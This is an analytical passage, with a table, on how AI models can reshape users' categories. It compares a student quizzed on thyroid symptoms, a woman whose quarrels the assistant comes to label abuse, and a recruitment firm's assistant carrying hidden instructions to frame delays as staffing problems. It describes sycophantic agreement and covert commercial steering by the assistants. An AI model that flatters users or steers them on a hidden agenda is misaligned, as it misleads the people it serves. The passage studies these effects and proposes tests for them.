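Suppose a medical student asks an assistant to quiz her every evening. She used to see tiredness, weight gain and feeling cold as separate complaints, but learns to see them as possible signs of an underactive thyroid. In a second case, a woman tells an assistant about each quarrel with her partner, and after some months describes ordinary quarrels as abuse. In a third, a recruitment company gives managers a free assistant with hidden instructions to describe delays as staffing problems whenever that description is accurate.

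| Test | Student | Quarrels | Recruitment company | Extra measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Passes, since she asked to learn | Unclear, since nobody intended it | Fails | Sorting again after disclosure, and the company's instructions |
| Endorsement | Probably passes | Unreliable | Unclear until she knows about the instructions | Preferences of people who started with different categories |
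| Accuracy and usefulness | Passes if her diagnoses are right | Depends on the relationship | May pass | Results in new cases |
| Concentration | Minor concern | Concern if many users change | Serious if most managers use it | Similarity between users, and the assistant's share of the market |

The student's case is the easiest, but she could still overuse her new category. Her teachers could test her on patients who have the same symptoms but a different illness, such as depression. If a whole year of students learned from one model, the teachers should also check whether the students all misdiagnose the same patients, because they can't correct one another if they all miss the same rare disease.

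The assistant knows about the quarrels only from the woman's account, and it may agree with her too readily. Ghosh and colleagues describe research in which overly agreeable chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did. Such chatbots may also make users less willing to repair a conflict and surer that they are right. The woman's endorsement of the new category can't settle whether it is right. If she has learned that victims often make excuses for their partners, she may take her doubts as further evidence of abuse. But a woman whose partner really is abusive might have the same doubts, and the new word could be the first accurate description of her situation.

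Accuracy therefore matters most here. Researchers could show her descriptions of fictional couples, ranging from an argument about dishes to threats and control over money, see where she starts to call the behaviour abuse, and compare her boundary with those of people who work with victims. Even these experts' boundary might be too narrow, since the law has widened. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in a relationship a crime only in 2015. This test would also show only how she uses the word. To find out whether the word fits her own relationship, someone would have to learn more about the relationship than she has told the assistant.

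The tests give the most conflicting results for the recruitment company's assistant. Everything it says is true, and a manager whose team is too small may be glad that she hired someone. But the company profits when she hires, and it hid its instructions to the assistant. Disclosure would weaken the objection that the influence is hidden, but it would do little about concentration if most managers in an industry used the same assistant. Article 5(1)(a) might apply if the assistant led a small business into ruinous hiring, but probably not if a large company only hired one more engineer than it needed.

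A researcher could find out what the company's instructions change by comparing its assistant's replies with those of an assistant whose owner has no interest in recruitment. Some of the managers' messages should describe fully staffed teams. If the company's assistant still describes a staffing problem in those teams, its descriptions are inaccurate as well as one-sided, and the manager who needed another engineer was lucky that the company's interest matched her own.
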